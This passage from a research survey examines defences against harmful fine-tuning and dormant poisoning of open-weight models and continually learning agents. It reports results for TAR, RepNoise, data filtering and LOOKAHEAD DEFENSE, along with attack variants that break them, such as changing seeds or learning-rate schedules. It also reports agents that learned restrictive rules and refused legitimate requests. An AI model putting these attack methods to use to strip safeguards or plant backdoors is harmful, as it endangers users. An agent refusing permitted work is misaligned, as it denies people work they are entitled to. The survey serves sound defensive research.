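| Agent's model | Legitimate requests completed: no remedy | With a legitimate example | With the breadth check |
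|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The original attack still failed under both remedies, but neither restored all the lost work. In some cases the agent refused requests that the corrected rule explicitly allowed.

The same harm can occur without an attacker. The tool's judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague or summarising a restricted discussion for someone entitled to read it. These mistakes can produce restrictive rules just as an attack can, although the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

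## Models trained to resist learning harmful behaviour

The defences described so far check an agent's lessons or limit who can supply them. A developer can also change the model before release to make harmful lessons harder to learn. Most research on this concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Filters and account rules are useless for these models because attackers train them on their own computers.

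Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's safe behaviour or adds harmful behaviour. It is usually easy because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests hides its harmful abilities without removing them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples.

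### Making harmful training as hard as starting from scratch

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set the goal of raising the data and computation needed to adapt a model to a harmful task, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. Ideally, an attacker would do no better with the released model than with random weights. For an attacker who has n harmful examples, they measure

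advantage(n) = score(released model, n) − score(random weights, n)

where each score is the best the attacker can reach after trying many training settings. The defence succeeds fully if the advantage is zero or negative.

The researchers tested the idea on a very small language model that read short biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but resist being trained to identify the person's gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to identify gender, then adjusted the original weights to make that attack less successful. Afterwards, real attacks worked about as well as training from random weights, and the model could still identify professions. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning,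 had no effect on later attacks.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) turns this goal into four conditions:

- Resistance means that harmful training fails, or at least takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability means that the model still does harmless tasks about as well as before.
- Generalisation means that the defence also works against harmful examples the developer didn't have.
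- Trainability means that the model can still learn harmless tasks in about the same number of steps.

The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that can't learn anything is still protected from learning harmful behaviour. But an agent that is supposed to learn in use must remain trainable.

### Simulating attacks on a larger model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar method, called TAR, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They first scrambled the model's internal responses to text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. They then repeated the following procedure 750 times:

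1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the dangerous subject for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much the attacked model can now predict about the subject.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain.
4. In the same adjustment, preserve the model's performance on harmless text.

The procedure minimises

λ·E[L(attack(θ))] + R(θ)

where θ stands for the original weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, L for how confidently the attacked model predicts dangerous text, and R for the loss of performance on harmless text. E is the average over different attacks, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to resisting them.

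Tamirisa and colleagues tested dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. In biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, while models with the other defences averaged at least 61%. But TAR reduced accuracy on harmless subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the three dangerous subjects they tested.

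TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. This matters for a deployed agent because an attacker often wants to change its behaviour rather than teach it new facts.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers, called a representation, that later layers use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, reasoned that harmful fine-tuning is quick because the representations of harmful text still contain everything needed to produce more of it. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

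harmless error + α·(distance from noise) − β·(harmful error)

The first term keeps the model good at harmless tasks. The second pushes the representations of harmful text in every layer towards random noise, and the third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The constants α and β set the balance between them.

In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers. A classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Giving the undefended model extra safety training before the attack did not make it more resistant.

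A model trained with RepNoise scored within two percentage points of the original model on seven standard benchmarks, and it learned five new, harmless writing tasks about as well. The defence depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues left the first ten or so unchanged, the attack worked as well as it did on an undefended model.

RepNoise's weak point was generalisation. It resisted attacks using kinds of harm left out of the defence, such as violence or privacy violations, as long as the examples came from the same dataset the defence used. Harmful questions from a different dataset could break it. This matters for a live agent because an attacker supplying new material is unlikely to choose examples that resemble the developer's.

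### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing documents about biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword check, and in one version a small classifier checked some of the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

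The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training did. Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. Assuming each processor rents for 3 dollars an hour, an attack costs only about 100 dollars, although the attacker also has to find the text.

Supplying that much text through a deployed agent would cost far more. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, 305 million tokens would take 305,000 conversations. At the invented retailer's prices, those conversations would cost about $6,700 without account rules and $479,000 with both the cap and the history requirement.

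However, an attacker may not need to change the weights. The filtered models could answer dangerous questions when the relevant passage was in their input. Circuit breaking, which scrambles harmful representations much as RepNoise does, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

Filtering is also better suited to withholding facts than to preventing harmful habits. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses, but a coding agent needs to know what insecure code looks like to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats, but this had no clear benefit and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

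### When a new random seed breaks the defence

Fine-tuning usually presents the examples in a random order set by a number called a seed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise with five seeds each. In each of the three attacks they repeated on TAR, the most successful run recovered more than 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. For RepNoise, the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates (the size of each adjustment) made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

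If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five attempts on average, so the defence still multiplies the attacker's work by five. But that is a modest gain when an attempt takes only hours and the attacker can repeat it unnoticed.

Small changes to the attack's training settings worked even better. TAR made the first few adjustments of an attack extremely large, which damaged the model and prevented it from learning. Qi and colleagues avoided this by starting with smaller adjustments, increasing them over 100 steps instead of 30, and then gradually reducing them. The attack then succeeded consistently.

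The TAR model also had side effects that the original tests had missed. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school maths problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. It gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder. They recommend stating exactly which attacks a defence has withstood, as manufacturers do for safes certified to resist a skilled burglar with ordinary tools for 15 minutes. They quote an earlier claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version of the TAR paper claims only hundreds. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that how well TAR works depends on the attacker's settings, but report that they could fix particular weaknesses.

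### Stronger tests and weaker attackers

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. At least one attack on every model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

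They then tested a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. One was Booster, which strengthens a model before release. The table shows the harmfulness scores after this attack.

| Model | Defence | Without defence | With tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

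The same defences left every score at 0.82 or higher against the full attack. They also reduced the models' general abilities, though usually by less than their untuned versions did.

The weaker attack is closer to what someone can do to a live agent, because the operator decides how many steps to take and honest users supply most of the data. But Hossain and colleagues allowed it only 64 steps. An agent that took 64 steps in every five-hour cycle would take about 2,150 in a week, so a slow attacker could have many times more steps than they tested.

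Another line of research tries to slow harmful training by reshaping the loss, a measure of how far a model is from having learned something. Training adjusts the model's weights in steps that reduce the loss. If the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another, the steps have to be small enough for the steep direction, so progress in the gentle one is slow. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses this effect in a simple linear model.

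The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In a simple case, each step reduces the remaining distance in the direction of smallest curvature by a fraction 1/κ. Covering half the distance takes about seven steps if κ is 10 and 693 if κ is 1,000. The aim is a high condition number for harmful tasks and a low one for harmless tasks. If a harmful lesson and an honest one require the same change in the weights, learning slows equally for both, so the A/H ratio is 1.

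According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), harmful training can still make rapid progress despite a high condition number if the slope is steep at the released weights. The paper's method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the model where the slope for harmful tasks is nearly zero. In the paper's tests, BECON increased resistance to harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the ability to learn harmless tasks.

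An attacker who has the weights could switch to a training method that corrects for curvature, but a user of a deployed agent can't, because the operator chooses the method. Defences like BECON might therefore work better on a deployed agent than on an open-weight model, provided the operator doesn't adopt such a method to speed up legitimate learning.

### Teaching harm through rewards

The tests of TAR and RepNoise used supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies answers for the model to imitate. Agents that learn from ratings instead use reinforcement learning or related methods such as DPO. In a reverse preference attack, the attacker rewards harmful answers and penalises refusals. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves reinforcement learning out of its framework but cites evidence that attackers can use it. Rosati and colleagues call for tests on reversed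 DPO, so the published results for RepNoise are weak evidence of how well it would protect an agent that learns from ratings.

Resistance to ratings could be easier to achieve in one respect, because an attacker who can only rate the agent's own answers has few chances to reward a harmful answer that rarely appears. If a defence reduces that answer's probability from one half to one in 1,000, the formula given earlier for chat models implies that ratings push towards it about 250 times less strongly.

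This protection disappears if users can submit both answers in a comparison. Reversed DPO can then train the model directly on a harmful answer that it would almost never have written.

An operator can add a penalty during training whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse known harmful requests. The penalty depends on how the model changes, so in principle it works the same way whether ratings or examples cause the change. But it also makes it harder for honest users to correct a model that refuses too much.

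### Poison that harmless training activates

An operator who builds an agent on someone else's open model also risks dormant poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model before release so that it appears safe but becomes harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker simulates the fine-tuning that later users are likely to do, much as TAR simulates an attack, but adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning brings out the harmful behaviour.

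Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, extended the attack to agents that use tools. One poisoned model took the attacker's intended actions in 1% of tests before fine-tuning on harmless examples of tool use, and in 98.7% afterwards. The harmful behaviour also spread to tools the attacker hadn't included in the poisoning. If an agent learns in use, honest users alone could provide the examples that activate the poison.

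The defence relies on the attacker having to make the model behave safely at first. Before any further training, the defence records the model's responses to 50 harmful requests. The model also writes a harmless version of each request. For example, it might change a request to install software from an untrusted link into a request to open the official download page. This collection is called a safety buffer.

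The second part, LOOKAHEAD DEFENSE, previews each training step before applying it. It adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty equal to μ times the average of

max(0, δ) + max(0, δ̃)

over the 50 pairs. δ measures how much less likely the original safe response becomes for the harmful request, δ̃ measures how much more likely the same response becomes for the harmless version, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Both changes are differences in the logarithm of the probability. If the next step would reduce the chance of refusing a harmful request from 90% to 60%, δ is 0.41. If it would also reduce the chance of refusing the harmless version from 5% to 2%, δ̃ is negative and adds nothing.

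In tests on two language agents, the defence reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning to 3.5% in one agent, and from 90.2% to 13.0% in the other. Both agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained without the defence.

Lee and colleagues also trained a poisoned chat model in three rounds, on maths, medical questions and programming. The table shows how often it gave harmful responses and how often it refused harmless requests. The last column shows how well it learned the maths.

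| Defence | Harmful responses after rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Harmless requests refused after rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Maths score after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% / 64.5% / 73.0% | 0.8% / 2.4% / 0.4% | 72.5% |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 0% / 1.0% / 1.0% | 44.0% / 25.2% / 23.2% | 73.8% |
| Lisa | 4.5% / 1.5% / 23.0% | 6.0% / 18.8% / 8.8% | 78.5% |
| SafeDelta | 0.5% / 0% / 0% | 14.4% / 17.6% / 16.4% | 59.1% |
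| LOOKAHEAD DEFENSE | 1.0% / 1.0% / 1.5% | 2.0% / 5.6% / 3.6% | 74.1% |

SafeDelta's maths score is the same as the clean model's before any maths training, which suggests that it prevented most of the maths learning as well as the harm. Lisa worked for two rounds but not the third, so a single-round test can be misleading for an agent that keeps learning.

LOOKAHEAD DEFENSE did well on both harm and usefulness, but these tests used harmless training data. An attacker who could keep supplying poisoned data might look for behaviour that none of the 50 pairs covers. The defence also needs extra computation at every step.

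### What carries over to an agent that learns in use

The operator of a live agent has several advantages over the developer of an open model. Users of the agent can't choose the learning rate or repeat an attack with new seeds, as Qi and colleagues could. The operator can also stop training, limit the size of an update or reject a version that fails its evaluation gate. However, an attacker may still get another chance with every update. With a new version every five hours, five attempts would take about a day.

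Lee and colleagues' defence uses this control during training. TAR and RepNoise have to work without later help, and their protection may weaken as the agent learns. When Rosati and colleagues trained a RepNoise model on a harmless writing task and then attacked it, its harmfulness score reached 0.27 in the worst case, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without the harmless training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge they had filtered out.

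However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that pretraining filters will probably give much less protection when an agent keeps learning, because it can learn the missing material after release. The agent could find a dangerous paper on the web, save a summary in persistent memory and use it in later sessions without any change to its weights. An operator who filters pretraining data therefore also has to filter what the agent reads and remembers, which could prevent it from helping legitimate biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users' models access to a separate database of this dangerous knowledge.

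### Safety training between updates

An operator can also repeat the model's safety training as the agent learns. One possibility, from the same essay, is to give the model a small amount of character training, which teaches it stable values and habits, each day before redeploying it. Training between updates could repair damage before it accumulates. Rosati and colleagues found that extra safety training gave no resistance, but they did all of it before the attack, so their result doesn't rule this out.

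To see how this changes an attacker's costs, suppose each update adds an amount a of harmful learning and the safety training then removes a fraction r of all the harmful learning present. The total approaches

a(1 − r)/r

If r is one half, the total never exceeds one update's worth. An attacker who needs ten updates' worth can no longer get it by waiting and has to supply more than ten times as much poisoned material in each update. If r is only 0.2, the limit is four updates' worth.

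Lessons from honest users can fade in the same way. If each round of safety training also erased 5% of what the agent had learned from its users, the agent could never retain more than 19 updates' worth of learning. With a new version every five hours, that is about four days' worth. The operator could replay important lessons from honest users alongside the safety training, but would have to know which lessons those were.

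Mixing safety examples into training may have another drawback. Harmful responses stayed at or below 1% in all three rounds, but the model refused 23% to 44% of harmless requests. Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones could help, since leaving them out of LOOKAHEAD DEFENSE raised its refusal rate after the first round from 2.0% to 25.6%.

Repeated training can correct only behaviour that its examples bring out. A backdoor may survive every round if its cue never appears in those examples, and the fraction r for that behaviour could be close to zero. The operator would then pay for training that makes the agent learn less from honest users without making that attack any harder.
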